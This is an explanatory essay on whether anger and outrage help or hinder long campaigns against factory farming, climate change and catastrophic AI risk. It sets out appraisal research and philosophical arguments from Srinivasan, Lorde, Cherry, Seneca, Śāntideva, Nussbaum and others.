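# Do Anger and Outrage Help or Hinder Long-Run Efforts to Reduce Large-Scale Suffering and Risk?

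## What moral emotions are, and why their place in long campaigns is disputed

Moral emotions, such as anger at injustice, compassion and guilt, are those people feel in response to right and wrong or to the welfare of others. They matter in campaigns against large harms because campaigners rarely gain anything personally, so their motive has to come from concern for others. People who spend decades trying to reduce factory farming, climate change or catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether anger is a good motive to rely on.

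People often associate anger with activism. In *Reimagining violence*, Ali, da Silveira and colleagues (2026) asked 444 people in 64 countries which five emotions came to mind when they thought of political activism that mattered to them. About 39% named anger, 33% hope and 9% empathy, and anger and hope were the pair most often named together. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, and 41% reported no involvement in activism, so the answers are better evidence of what people associate with activism than of what keeps campaigners involved.

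### The emotions in one example

In a widely used definition from *The Moral Emotions* (Haidt, 2003), an emotion is moral to the degree that it arises easily over events in which the person has no stake and inclines the person to act in ways that benefit others or uphold the social order. Anger can score high on both, as with indignation on behalf of strangers, or low on both, as with a violent rage over sexual frustration. Haidt also counts emotions that lead people to ostracise others or take revenge, so "moral" is not a term of praise here. The handbook chapter *Moral Emotions* (2025) applies the stricter test of whether the emotion tends to benefit the community. Anger clearly passes this test, and contempt does less well.

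An everyday example helps distinguish the terms. In January, Maria learns that the old man in the flat below hers has had no heating for three weeks and that the landlord has ignored his calls.

Anger is a response to a perceived wrong for which the person holds someone responsible, and it makes them want to confront the wrongdoer or correct the wrong. Maria wants the landlord to repair the boiler. She may also want him punished for those three weeks, and even people with nothing at stake can strongly want a wrongdoer punished. In one experiment that Haidt describes, viewers watched film clips of injustice and rated several possible endings. They were unsatisfied when the victim forgave the wrongdoer and grew from the loss. They preferred endings in which the wrongdoer suffered, knew why, and if possible suffered in public.

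Moral outrage is anger at the violation of a moral standard, often on behalf of others and often expressed in public. Maria's anger becomes outrage when she posts a photograph of the old man's thermometer and writes that no landlord should get away with this. *Anger as a moral emotion*, Lomas's review of 175 papers, notes that researchers also separate anger at unfair treatment from empathic anger, which people feel when someone they care about comes to harm. Maria is fond of her neighbour and may feel both, while a stranger who reads her post would be angry mainly at the unfairness.

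Contempt is an emotion in which we judge a person or group to be beneath regard. If Maria felt contempt for the landlord, she might not bother to phone him because, unlike someone who was angry, she wouldn't expect him to improve. Haidt describes contempt as a cool emotion that weakens compassion and leads people to treat its object with less warmth and respect. Some psychologists doubt that it is a distinct emotion and regard it as a lasting attitude. According to *Moral Emotions*, contempt can grow out of unresolved anger.

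People who feel guilty blame themselves. Maria feels guilty because she saw her neighbour wearing a coat indoors two weeks ago and did not ask why, and now she wants to make up for it.

Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a wish to relieve it. Maria feels compassion when she takes an electric heater downstairs. Empathic distress can start from the same sight, but the person shares the other's pain so fully that it overwhelms them, and they tend to withdraw. In that case, Maria would find the visit unbearable and start using the back stairs. Haidt calls this reaction distress at another's distress, and treats it more as a precursor of compassion than as an emotion in its own right. Newborns already show it when they hear another baby cry.

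Arguments about how to campaign also constantly involve curiosity, urgency and efficacy, which are not moral emotions in Haidt's sense. Curiosity here means the wish to find out what is true and what works, even if the answer contradicts one's current view. Maria might ask whether the landlord ever received the calls, or whether the gas supplier is at fault. Urgency is the sense that action must come soon because delay is harmful, and Maria would feel it if a hard frost were forecast. Efficacy is the belief that a problem can be solved and that one's own or one's group's action can help solve it. Maria has it if she thinks that the council can order repairs and that the other tenants would sign a complaint. Signing would be a small act of collective action, which covers anything people do to improve the situation of a group or cause, from signing a petition to breaking the law in protest.

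### How anger arises

Why would Maria feel anger and not fear or sadness? The main psychological answer is appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from a person's interpretation of an event and not from the event itself. Put together from several versions of the theory, the path to anger has four steps:

1. Maria sees a harm. Something she cares about has gone wrong.
2. She blames an agent. The landlord could have acted and did not.
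3. She feels certain about what happened and who is at fault.
4. She believes that something can be done about it.

The theories agree that anger involves harm and blame. In *Emotion and Adaptation*, Smith and Lazarus say anger arises when an event matters to a person, goes against what they want, and is someone else's responsibility, a pattern they call "other-blame". On their view, anger serves to remove the source of a harm, and blame identifies that source. Certainty plays a larger part in other theories, such as that of Roseman, Spindel and Jose, who sort emotions partly by who or what caused an event and partly by how certain it is. *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task* divides the belief that something can be done into two judgements: control (whether human action could change the outcome) and power (whether the person has the means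 to change it). Anger goes with high control and high power, fear with high control but low power, and sadness with little of either.

If one of these beliefs changes, the emotion should change too. If nobody is to blame but the pipes may burst tonight and flood Maria's flat, she faces an uncertain danger and feels fear. If the old man has already died of the cold, the loss is beyond repair and she feels sadness. Compassion requires fewer beliefs than any of these emotions, since Maria can feel it because the old man is cold, whoever is at fault.

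*Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) pooled 309 studies and found that three-quarters of the links theorists had predicted between appraisals and emotions were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Its figures for five emotions show that blaming others most clearly sets anger apart.

| Emotion | What Maria believes | Correlation with holding others responsible |
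|---|---|---|
| Anger | The landlord let this happen | .37 (49 studies) |
| Fear | The pipes may burst tonight | .07, not significant (12 studies) |
| Sadness | The old man is gone for good | .11 (15 studies) |
| Guilt | She noticed and did nothing | −.01, not significant (16 studies) |
| Compassion | He is cold, whoever is at fault | −.10, not significant (4 studies) |

Perceived unfairness and perceived harm each predicted anger about as strongly as blame did, though only three studies had measured perceived harm. Similarly, in *Cognitive Appraisals Affect Both Embodiment of Thermal Sensation and Its Mapping*, people reporting on how hot or cold they felt tended towards anger or dislike when they held another person responsible for it.

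The evidence for harm, unfairness and blame as sources of anger is much firmer than the evidence for certainty and the belief that something can be done. Yeo and Ong found no significant link between anger and certainty. People who felt able to cope with a situation reported less anger (a correlation of −.24 across 23 studies). People who felt in control of it also reported less anger, but this link was weaker. These results do not quite refute the four-step account, because the coping measure concerns a person's ability to cope with and adapt to the situation, as a tenant with a spare heater can. The belief that the landlord will give way if the tenants combine is different, and closer to what campaigners mean by efficacy. Efficacy may have more to do with what people do once they are angry than with whether they become angry.

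These figures are correlations, and the influence probably runs both ways. Blame produces anger, and according to *Moral Emotions*, anger makes people more likely to judge that someone is to blame.

### Feeling, expressing and arousing anger

Arguments about anger in campaigns often fail to distinguish between what an advocate feels, what an advocate expresses, and what a campaign tries to arouse in other people. Anger can be present in any one of these without the others. A tenant may be furious about a broken boiler and still write her landlord a courteous letter, because she thinks it will get the boiler mended sooner. A professional organiser may give a blistering speech while feeling calm. A leaflet that lists only dates and indoor temperatures, in an even tone, may leave every tenant in the building angry.

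An expressed emotion also doesn't reliably produce the same emotion in the people who see it. *Moral Emotions* reports an experiment in which participants who saw an angry face then felt more guilt, while those who saw a disgusted face felt more shame. Haidt notes that people who feel neglected in a close relationship commonly try to make the other person feel guilty, and that this often works. A landlord, a meat company or a minister may not respond as a partner would, since guilt is strongest between people who are close.

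The distinction between feeling anger and expressing it affects what a piece of evidence can prove. If a survey found that angry people were more likely to join protests, that would be a result about felt anger. It would leave open whether an angry speaker wins over an audience that wasn't already angry. Similarly, a finding that hostile slogans put bystanders off would not show that protesters ought to feel differently, because they might only need to change their slogans.

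### What sets large-scale suffering and neglected risks apart

Maria's case has nearly all the features that make moral emotions come easily. The victim is one man she knows, the landlord is identifiable, and she will find out within days whether her complaint worked. Campaigns against large-scale suffering have far fewer of these features, and campaigns about neglected risks (possible large harms that receive little effort relative to their size) may have none.

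The victims are often far away, not yet born, or not human. Many are statistical. A campaigner can estimate how many people a future pandemic would kill, for example, but cannot point to any one of them. People tend to feel less compassion for such victims. Haidt observes that people feel compassion most readily for relatives and others close to them. It also tends to fade when there are many victims instead of one. *Moral Emotions* adds that empathy often fails towards those unlike us. Someone working on behalf of billions of farmed chickens may well feel less about them on an ordinary day than Maria feels about her neighbour.

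There is also often no single wrongdoer. Emissions come from power companies and governments, but also from billions of people heating their homes. Responsibility for a factory farm falls partly on the farmer, the supermarket, the shopper and the legislator. People within such systems can sincerely pass the blame along, and Smith and Lazarus describe how people whose jobs require them to inflict harm point to the job in the hope of deflecting anger. It is harder still to feel anger about a harm that may never happen. According to appraisal theory, an uncertain danger should produce fear. To feel anger about it, a person has to see a present wrong, for example that a company is risking other people's lives without their consent.

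Feedback is slow and sometimes never comes. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, the people who worked to prevent it may have succeeded, or it might not have happened anyway. Smith and Lazarus describe emotion as part of a continuing exchange in which a person acts, the situation changes, and the person's appraisals and feelings change in response. When the effects of an action stay unclear for years, little can correct a mistaken judgement about who is to blame or whether a tactic is working.

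Urgency makes sense to Maria on the night of a frost, but a campaigner may have to live with it for thirty years. Long strain without relief can end in burnout, which is exhaustion and loss of motivation, often followed by withdrawal from the work. Research on everyday emotion covers much shorter periods. In *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008) tested Smith and Lazarus's theory by having 33 people record their feelings and appraisals nine times a day for two weeks. Such studies were not designed to show what anger does to a person over a working life.

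### Three positions and four questions

Defenders of anger hold that it is the fitting response to injustice and that movements need its energy to force change. Critics hold that it makes people want retribution and distorts their judgement, so campaigners should act from other motives. Others would keep anger but balance it with compassion, curiosity and urgency.

Part of this disagreement is philosophical, since anger might be a fitting response to a wrong even if it does no good. Much of the rest is about four factual questions. Does anger move people to act? Does it keep advocates going over many years, or wear them out? How do people outside a movement respond when its members express anger? And does anger lead campaigners to blame the wrong people or adopt harmful tactics?

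## The case for anger

In 1965 the Cambridge Union, a student society, debated whether the American dream had come at the expense of black Americans. The writer James Baldwin argued that it had. He described slavery in the first person, saying that he had picked the cotton and built the railroads for nothing. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr., didn't deny the injustice, but he asked what could practically be done about it and warned that black anger would end in white violence.

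In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Srinivasan (2018) calls this kind of reply the counterproductivity critique, which says that victims should give up their anger because it will only make things worse for them. Defenders of anger usually answer that it does good. Srinivasan grants for the sake of argument that it generally does harm, and asks whether anger could still be the right response.

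### Why anger can be right even when it does no good

Srinivasan gives the example of an unfaithful lover who says, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". Even if the prediction is true, it is no defence, and it gives the other person something new to be angry about. In private life, people treat the question of whether anger is deserved as separate from the question of whether it will help. Srinivasan thinks that they should do the same in politics. Her argument has six steps:

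1. To be angry about something is to see it as wrong. Someone disappointed by a friend's betrayal wishes it hadn't happened, while someone angry about it feels that the friend *shouldn't* have done it.
2. Anger is therefore apt, or fitting, only if there was a real wrong. The angry person must also know about the wrong, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. The consequences of the anger are irrelevant to whether it is apt.
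3. Apt anger is valuable in itself. It is a way of appreciating an injustice, which is more than knowing that the injustice exists, and it calls on other people to appreciate it too.
4. Apt anger sometimes makes victims worse off. They then have to choose between responding fittingly to the wrong and protecting their own interests.
5. Anyone who concludes that these victims shouldn't be angry has to explain why their interests always outweigh the aptness of their anger. Until someone does, the conclusion doesn't follow.
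6. Having to make this choice is itself an injustice, because anger harms victims largely through the way other people treat them when they are angry. Srinivasan calls this affective injustice.

The second step makes aptness depend on facts that the angry person may have wrong. Suppose Maria's landlord never received the old man's calls and had no way of knowing about the boiler. Maria's anger would be understandable, but Srinivasan would call it "excused but inapt". Aptness also depends on what counts as a wrong, and Bertram (2019) points out in *Haters gonna hate* that deciding this requires a separate theory of morality. A vegan and a pig farmer could both accept Srinivasan's account and still disagree about whether anger at pig farming is apt.

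In *Oppositional Anger*, Fakhoury (2021) denies that a person's own reason for anger must match the fact that justifies it. This matters for harms done by whole systems, since a single video may anger a person even if the stronger grounds for anger are how an entire industry works.

The third step is the easiest to reject. Srinivasan supports it by imagining a person who holds all the correct moral beliefs and always does her duty, but feels nothing about the injustices she knows of. She thinks most people would say this person lacks something. A sceptic could reply that the person acts perfectly and so lacks nothing that matters. Srinivasan answers that, by the same reasoning, beauty, truth and knowledge would have no value beyond their usefulness. A campaigner who cares only about how much suffering there is could accept that conclusion and still reject the third step.

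Srinivasan doesn't say that victims should always be angry. Baldwin believed that his writing did more good when he set aside his justified daily rage, and she allows that such a sacrifice may be worth making. But she objects that critics like Buckley don't treat it as a sacrifice. She compares their advice to telling women how to avoid rape, which may be sound but treats other people's wrongdoing as a fixed fact and leaves the victim responsible for working around it. In an interview also called *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan and Law (2025) discuss a Palestinian student in the United States who risks deportation for speaking out about Gaza. A caring friend might well advise her to hide her anger. Srinivasan thinks this could be good advice and still be part of the injustice the student faces.

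Srinivasan doubts that most people can feel angry without showing it, as a critic might ask victims to do. For someone who grew up raising her voice when angry, raising her voice is part of being angry, and she could stop only after long retraining. Nonviolent movements do train their members to stay outwardly calm even while someone is assaulting them, though Srinivasan says that people find this much easier to learn in a group than alone. A professional campaigner who writes courteous letters while furious has probably had some of this practice, which a new member probably lacks.

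### Anger as information and energy

The black feminist poet Audre Lorde defended anger as useful. In *The Uses of Anger*, a speech to the 1981 conference of the National Women's Studies Association, she said that anger "is loaded with information and energy" (Lorde, 1981). She recalled a white woman who asked her to say how she felt, but not too harshly, or the woman could not hear her. Lorde wondered whether the real obstacle was her manner or the prospect that the woman's life might have to change. She also complained that the association had refused to waive the registration fee for poor women and women of colour who wanted to run workshops, which kept many of them away from a conference about racism. A listener who objected only to Lorde's tone would have missed this problem, which the association had the power to fix.

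Lorde distinguished anger from hatred, whose object she said was death and destruction. Anger, she wrote, is "a grief of distortions between peers, and its object is change". She had little patience for guilt, which she thought usually ends in defensiveness. She didn't think raw anger was useful either. Her own anger had damaged her when she kept it silent, and she had to learn how to use it. She argued that by putting their anger into precise words and then into action, women find out who their allies and enemies are.

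Friedrich (2024) argues in *The Bellwether of Oppression* that if people become angry only when someone breaks a moral rule they already accept, anger can draw their attention to a wrong but can't teach them about a kind of wrong they had never recognised. He proposes instead that anger begins when something blocks what a person is trying to do, as when a vending machine takes their money and dispenses nothing. The feeling reveals a practical problem, but working out what has gone wrong and who is responsible takes interpretation and political work that may not succeed. If he is right, anger is a good reason to investigate who is responsible, but poor evidence that the first person suspected is to blame.

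The philosopher Myisha Cherry develops Lorde's point about energy in *On Channeling the Rage of Audre Lorde to Combat Racial Injustice*, an excerpt from her book *The Case for Rage* (2021). She argues that anger makes people eager to act, confident in their own powers and optimistic about success. These traits are useful in a struggle as long as the one against racism, where a year of backlash may follow a year of progress. She cites psychological experiments for these effects, though how far they carry over to real campaigns is a separate question.

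Cherry concedes that every kind of rage supplies this fuel, including kinds that lead to hate crimes. In her view, some rage is good because of the action it leads to. She names five kinds that arise in response to racial injustice, real or imagined, and calls the good one Lordean rage. Silva's *Review of Myisha Cherry's 'The Case for Rage'* compares them by target, aim and outlook.

| Kind of rage | Whom the person blames | What the person wants | Outlook |
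|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue | Almost everyone | To cause harm | Nothing will ever change |
| Wipe | Another racial group, as a scapegoat | To get rid of that group | One side's gain is the other's loss |
| Ressentiment | Often every member of the dominant group | Revenge, and a share of the power they envy | Defined by reaction to the dominant group |
| Narcissistic | Whoever has wronged them personally | Justice for themselves alone | They are an exception and deserve better |
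| Lordean | People who commit racism or are complicit in it | Changed beliefs, policies and behaviour | Nobody is free until everyone is |

In Philosophy Talk's *Righteous Rage*, Cherry advises people to check their anger by asking whom or what they are angry at. Exclusive anger, such as that of white suffragists, becomes narcissistic. Silva thinks Lordean rage could plausibly be valuable outside the struggle against racism too. A campaigner angry about battery cages could pass Cherry's test if they wanted farmers to change how they keep hens, but would fail if they mainly wanted farmers to go bankrupt.

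The test is harder to apply to oneself. Silva notes that, by definition, Lordean rage is directed at the right people and rogue and wipe rage at the wrong ones. Showing that Lordean rage is good therefore doesn't show that a particular angry person has it. Cherry suggests that resistance from others pushes people with Lordean rage to keep re-examining their evidence. Silva replies that people with rogue or ressentiment rage also meet resistance, and that it may only make them more certain they are right.

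### What anger communicates

Anger also affects people who are not angry. When Maria posts about the cold flat, the other tenants learn that at least one person still expects a landlord to keep tenants warm. If nobody objected, they might reasonably conclude that the rule no longer held. Cherry argues similarly in an interview, *Anger as an appropriate power source for social justice* (Ober, 2021), that people who are angry at racism communicate the value of lives that racists treat as worth less.

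*Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* (2023) discusses an argument that sadness could not replace anger. Sadness responds to harm, whether from an earthquake or a crime, but it doesn't condemn anyone's choice. The paper adds that a person who is angry at a wrongdoer also takes the side of the wronged. The old man downstairs may be glad to have someone on his side even if the boiler stays broken.

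Defenders also regard anger as a sign of commitment. The communication researcher Monique Mitchell Turner, writing for the Rubin Museum, says that the intensity of people's anger proves their devotion, because indifferent people would not be angry. But even if angry people must care about something, calm people may care just as much. Callard reports in *Anger Management* that racism and sexism don't tend to make her angry, although she can become furious over things that others consider trivial. People can also exaggerate their anger to look good, which Cherry warns white allies against doing on social media. An angry post takes little effort to write, so it is weaker evidence of commitment than years of donations or unpaid work.

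Finally, anger gives people a reason not to do wrong. A landlord who ignores a broken boiler saves the price of a repair, but he may fix it if he expects the tenants to complain to the council and the neighbours to shun him. Srinivasan calls it naive to think that white America would have embraced Martin Luther King's vision without the threat posed by Malcolm X's angry defiance, though she asserts this in passing and gives no evidence. Proposals to condemn the staff of AI companies publicly rest on a similar hope that the pressure will change their behaviour.

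This penalty gives a wrongdoer a reason to improve only if improving will end it. *Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* gives the example of a driver who cuts in front of someone and then waves in apology, and the other driver's anger disappears. If the landlord expects the tenants to hate him whether or not he mends the boiler, their hatred gives him no reason to mend it, so Lorde's distinction between anger and hatred matters in practice.

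### Anger on behalf of others

Baldwin and Lorde were angry about wrongs done to themselves and to people like them. Most people who campaign against factory farming or future catastrophes are not the victims. The personal essay *Doing good ❤️ with anger 😡* describes how one such person came to think anger was one of their motives. The writer had given 10% of their income to charity since 2017, had stopped consuming animal products, and worked full time helping people plan careers that do more good. They would have said they did these things out of compassion or, in a more cynical mood, out of guilt and the wish to seem good.

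The writer then attended a weekend workshop in "radical honesty", where participants say what they normally hold back. When one man said he earned about £300,000 a year and would like to earn twice that, the writer told him in front of the group that they resented him for it. They had already become more aware of their anger over some months, largely through meditation. After the weekend they noticed still more of a low-level anger that they had long suppressed out of fear and shame and had mostly experienced as anxiety. They found it in their reactions to global poverty, to a video of workers beating pigs, and to governments' neglect of the risk of human extinction. Unlike their compassion, this anger directed their thoughts towards the perpetrators and away from the victims. Noticing it was a relief, and they expect it to help them do more good.

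This is one person's reinterpretation of choices made years earlier, prompted partly by a weekend at which the coaches deliberately encouraged anger. The account makes it plausible that anger can drive altruism without the altruist knowing, but it can't show how much of the giving anger caused. The writer also rejects half of the case for anger. They doubt that anger is ever objectively justified, because they think everyone's behaviour results from causes outside their control and so nobody is ultimately to blame. They value anger for what it does for them, and don't think readers should share it.

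Srinivasan mostly sets third parties aside, but her conditions for apt anger don't require the angry person to be the one wronged, so an advocate's anger can be apt too. She is wary of adding a rule that people may be angry only about what is close to them, which she thinks can turn into "a troubling moral parochialism". On her account, a person in London can be aptly angry about a pig farm in Iowa if the animals there are wronged and the person knows it.

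Anger on behalf of future people is less likely to meet the conditions. The wrong is usually a risk that someone is imposing now, and the advocate must know about it, but experts often disagree about how large such risks are. If an advocate is furious with a company over a danger that turns out to have been negligible, the anger was excused at best. Blame is also harder to assign. *Doing good ❤️ with anger 😡* attributes the neglect of extinction risk to some combination of institutions, politicians and voters, but can't identify anyone in particular as responsible.

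*Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* proposes a further condition, especially useful for testing advocates, that anger is justified as part of valuing something. A father who values his daughter is happy when she plays, worried when she is ill, grateful to the junior doctor who catches a dangerous mistake in her medication, and angry with the senior doctor who made it. The paper contrasts him with Brynn, who is constantly angry about abortion on behalf of "innocent children" but takes little interest in infant mortality or in cuts to programmes that protect unborn children from toxins. The paper calls anger this detached from other concern "ascopic". It is inconsistent and somewhat hypocritical, and it leads Brynn to care more about denouncing her opponents than about helping the children. According to the paper, many of those who protested the murder of George Floyd pass the test, because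 they were also heartbroken by his death and hopeful when they saw the crowds. An animal advocate who follows every scandal at a meat company but feels nothing when a million hens are moved out of cages would fail it.

Even when an advocate's anger is apt, it differs from a victim's in two ways. First, Cherry tells white allies to listen to people of colour and amplify their anger, and not to assume that feeling the same emotion means understanding the same experience, but hens and unborn people can't tell an advocate that the anger has missed the point. Second, if an advocate's anger backfires, the animals or future people may suffer rather than the advocate. Srinivasan finds it insensitive to lecture victims about results because they are the ones who suffer when their anger backfires, but she accepts that there can be moral reasons against anger that would harm others. The burden she places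 on critics in her fifth step is therefore much easier to meet for an advocate's anger. Asking an advocate to calm down for the sake of the hens also doesn't hold the hens responsible for their own mistreatment.

### Whether fitting anger is a good guide to action

An emotion can fit the facts and still be a poor guide to what to do. A surgeon operating on a child has good reason to be afraid, but fear may make her hands shake. Likewise, a campaigner may be right that a company has behaved disgracefully, but anger may lead them to choose a tactic that strengthens the company's position. Critics such as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum go further and argue that anger contains a wish for payback, and that this wish is itself a mistake.

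Srinivasan denies that anger has to involve a wish for revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to recognise the pain they caused without wanting them physically hurt. She accepts that anger may distort judgement but regards the size of the effect as an open empirical question. She thinks any distortion has to be weighed against what people learn through anger and the value of appreciating injustice. She doubts that people must always give up apt anger to assess evidence more neutrally. She also says that her argument doesn't defend angry violence, which she takes to be wrong whatever its results.

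This answers the charge that anger is always a mistake, but gives campaigners little guidance on what to do with it. In the interview with Law, Srinivasan says that apt anger is most often counterproductive where no movement exists to direct it. She says a good movement trains its members to distinguish momentary release from lasting change, to resist provocation, and to turn their anger away from scapegoats, and she cites the strict discipline of Gandhi's nonviolent campaigns. Cherry similarly advises angry people to find others who can help them judge whether their anger is right, and to break a huge goal into smaller, reachable ones.

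According to these replies, the value of anger in practice depends on training, planning and other people's judgement, which is a large concession to the critics. Movements are also responsible for how they treat their own members. Srinivasan is uneasy about the slogan "nurse your anger!" because it can show a lack of care for the person who is suffering, and a movement may end up using that person as a tool. A campaign that keeps its staff angry for twenty years because angry staff work harder would be open to the same objection.

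## The case against anger

Critics of anger usually argue that it backfires, that it involves a mistake even when the wrong is real, and that a person could do the same work better without it.

### Seneca on anger that obeys

In *On Anger*, written in the first century, the Roman Stoic Seneca describes anger as a desire to punish. He says wise men have called it a short madness because an angry person is deaf to reason. His imaginary opponent, a follower of Aristotle, argues that soldiers do nothing great without anger, so people should curb its excesses and keep the rest.

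Seneca thinks reason cannot control anger once it has taken hold. It is easier to keep anger out than to govern it afterwards, because anger changes the mind that would have to govern it. An angry person is like someone who has jumped off a cliff and can no longer choose to slow down. Aristotle had said that anger should serve as a soldier and not as a general. Seneca replies that anger that obeys reason isn't anger, which is obstinate by nature, and that anger that disobeys is as useless as a soldier who ignores the signal to retreat. Later in the same work he rejects Aristotle's comparison of passions to weapons, because a person can put down a weapon but not a passion.

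Seneca rejected anger but accepted severe punishment. He compares a good ruler to a doctor who starts by adjusting the patient's diet and turns to surgery only later. The ruler tries gentle words, then severe ones, then light and temporary punishments, and keeps the harshest penalties for the worst crimes. A campaign that writes privately to a company, then criticises it publicly, then organises a boycott follows much the same sequence, and no stage requires anger.

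The weak point in Seneca's argument is his definition. If anger is uncontrollable by definition, no emotion that people control can count as anger, and we learn little from his conclusion about what most people call anger. In *A Study of Virtuous and Vicious Anger*, the philosopher Cogley cites a study by the psychologist James Averill in which about half of angry episodes led to verbal aggression and only one in ten to physical aggression. Cogley adds that angry people are less likely to attack when the target can retaliate or when their own reputation would suffer. Seneca wrote that when angry men spare their enemies, another passion, such as fear or greed, has temporarily overpowered their anger. That fits the finding about retaliation. But if fear or concern for reputation can hold anger back, anger is more controllable than Seneca's comparison to falling off a cliff suggests.

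### Śāntideva on patience and causes

The Indian Buddhist monk Śāntideva wrote the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* in about the eighth century for people who had resolved to free all beings from suffering, however many lifetimes it took. The Tsadra Foundation's *Chapter 6* summarizes his chapter on patience and places it in a part of the book about keeping this resolve from declining. On this reading, anger is a private failing that also endangers the effort to free others from suffering.

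In the chapter's opening verses (printed in the University of New Mexico's *Continuing Sanskrit Reader*), Śāntideva warns that anger destroys the good built up over thousands of aeons of generosity. He writes that there is no evil like hatred and no discipline like patience. A person who hates, he says, cannot sleep, his friends fear him, and even dependants he has treated generously want to kill him.

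Śāntideva defines patience as the ability to meet harm without anger. He thinks people can learn it by practising on small discomforts, such as heat, hunger and insect bites, until they can bear large ones. He also tries to prevent anger, which he thinks grows from the dejection people feel when something they don't want happens or something blocks what they do want. He argues that dejection is unnecessary if there is a remedy and useless if there isn't. Friedrich also traces anger to blocked aims, but he treats it as a reason to investigate the obstacle, while Śāntideva would have people deal with the obstacle and let go of the anger.

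His best-known argument concerns blame, and it has four steps:

1. People don't get angry with bile, although Indian medicine held that an excess of it caused painful illness.
2. They don't because bile acts as conditions make it act.
3. People who do harm also act because of conditions, including a greed or anger that they did not choose to have.
4. So there is no more reason to be angry with them than with bile.

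Cogley mentions that the philosopher Derk Pereboom holds a similar modern view. Pereboom denies that people have the kind of free will that blame requires, and thinks human lives might well go better with less anger.

The obvious objection is that a farm manager, unlike bile, can listen, and hearing that he has done wrong may be one of the conditions that lead him to stop. Śāntideva can accept this, because it gives a reason to speak to the manager but no reason to want him hurt. A harder problem is that generous acts also have causes, so his argument seems to count against gratitude as much as against anger.

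The argument is most convincing for harms done by large systems. A supermarket buyer who turns down cage-free eggs may be trying to meet a target set by her manager, who may in turn answer to shareholders. Replacing the buyer would probably change nothing, so a campaigner who is furious with her has missed the conditions that shape the decision.

### Nussbaum's dilemma

The contemporary philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a narrower argument that does not depend on doubts about free will. She set it out in *Transitional Anger* (2015) and developed it in her book *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). She accepts that people do wrong, that victims are often right about who wronged them, and that what they lost really mattered. Her objection is to what an angry person then wants:

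1. Anger begins with damage to something a person cares about, which the person believes someone inflicted wrongfully.
2. It includes a wish that the wrongdoer suffer in some way. The wish may be mild, and the angry person may be content to leave the suffering to the courts or to fate.
3. This suffering might seem worth wanting because it makes up for the damage. Nussbaum calls this the road of payback.
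4. Or it might seem worth wanting because the wrong lowered the victim's standing, and bringing the wrongdoer down would reverse this. She calls this the road of status.
5. The road of payback rests on a false belief, because hurting the wrongdoer restores nothing.
6. The road of status can work, because humiliating someone does lower them relative to the victim. But it makes sense only if relative standing is what matters most, and caring about it that much is a moral error.

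Nussbaum regards payback as magical thinking. "It doesn't bring back the person who is dead", she told the *University of Chicago Magazine*. *Calm down, you'll make it worse* (2025) points out that she sees this first error as a failure of reason, not necessarily a moral failure, and thinks a sane person will soon move past it.

Maria's anger at the landlord illustrates the argument. She may want payback, so that he suffers because the old man suffered, or she may want to humiliate him because he treats tenants as beneath him. Even if she succeeds, the flat will still be cold. But she may instead want the council to fine him so that he and other landlords repair boilers sooner. Nussbaum does not object to that, because she accepts punishment meant to improve the future by deterring or reforming people, or by protecting others from them.

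In her view, a reasonable person who is angry will notice the problem and turn towards what would do some good, a shift she calls the Transition. She also describes a rarer emotion, Transition-Anger, that is forward-looking from the start. *Prospect*'s review, *Anger and Forgiveness*, gives the whole content of Transition-Anger as "How outrageous. Something should be done about that." A person who feels it recognizes a wrong and is moved to act, but doesn't wish for anyone to suffer.

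Nussbaum's main political examples are Mohandas Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela. She points out that King's "I Have a Dream" speech begins with the wrongs done to black Americans, as a call to anger might. King then compares the country to a debtor who has written a bad cheque. A creditor wants payment, and ruining the debtor would make payment less likely. Mandela said he struggled against his own anger in prison. As president, he supported the national rugby team, which many black South Africans associated with apartheid, because he needed white South Africans to feel they had a place in the new country.

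Nussbaum disagrees with Gandhi, who tied giving up anger to giving up violence. She thinks that a person without anger may still use force in self-defence. Mandela helped to found the armed wing of the African National Congress and treated nonviolence as a tactic. A campaigner who accepts Nussbaum's argument therefore still has to decide which tactics are justified.

She does allow that anger can alert people to an injustice and move them to act. Silva, in *The Efficacy of Anger*, takes her to hold that anger helps recruit people at first but that groups must leave it behind quickly to succeed, which many feminist theorists deny. It is also unclear what "quickly" means while the wrong continues. Hens stay caged, and each new video gives a campaigner another reason to be angry. The campaigner would have to make the Transition repeatedly for years, which looks more like Śāntideva's training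 than a single change of mind.

### Doing without anger

Critics of anger need to say what could replace any good it does. Pettigrove (2012), in *Meekness and 'Moral' Anger*, proposes meekness, a word most people now use for timidity. He takes the older meaning from David Hume and other eighteenth-century moralists, for whom a meek person "characteristically responds in a calm and kindly fashion to aggravating treatment". Meekness requires both self-control and goodwill, which distinguishes it from servility, where someone hides their anger for fear of punishment, and from indifference, where someone stays calm because they don't care. Hume's examples of meekness include Thomas Bilney, a priest who faced burning for heresy so calmly that even some Catholic clergy admired him.

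Pettigrove argues that meekness benefits both the meek and everyone around them. A politician who doesn't mind insults in the press can concentrate on her work, and people who stay calm can learn from criticism and keep working with colleagues who have behaved badly. Anger, by contrast, puts people on the defensive and distorts judgement. According to Big Think's *Why Meekness is a Virtue*, he compares anger to a smoke detector that gives more false alarms than true ones. Callahan (2012), writing in the Catholic magazine *America*, welcomed his case as support for a view she already held. She had once urged feminists to cultivate anger for energy, but changed her mind after the activist Dorothy Day wrote to ask her if anger wasn't a sin.

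Some philosophers think anger cannot be replaced in this way. Thomason describes the view that resentment is part of holding other people to moral expectations, so someone who never resented anything would not really be holding anyone to a standard. Pettigrove and Tanaka answer in *Anger and moral judgment* that the patient people whom Buddhist, Christian and Jewish writers have admired can judge some acts to be wrong without feeling angry about them or planning to.

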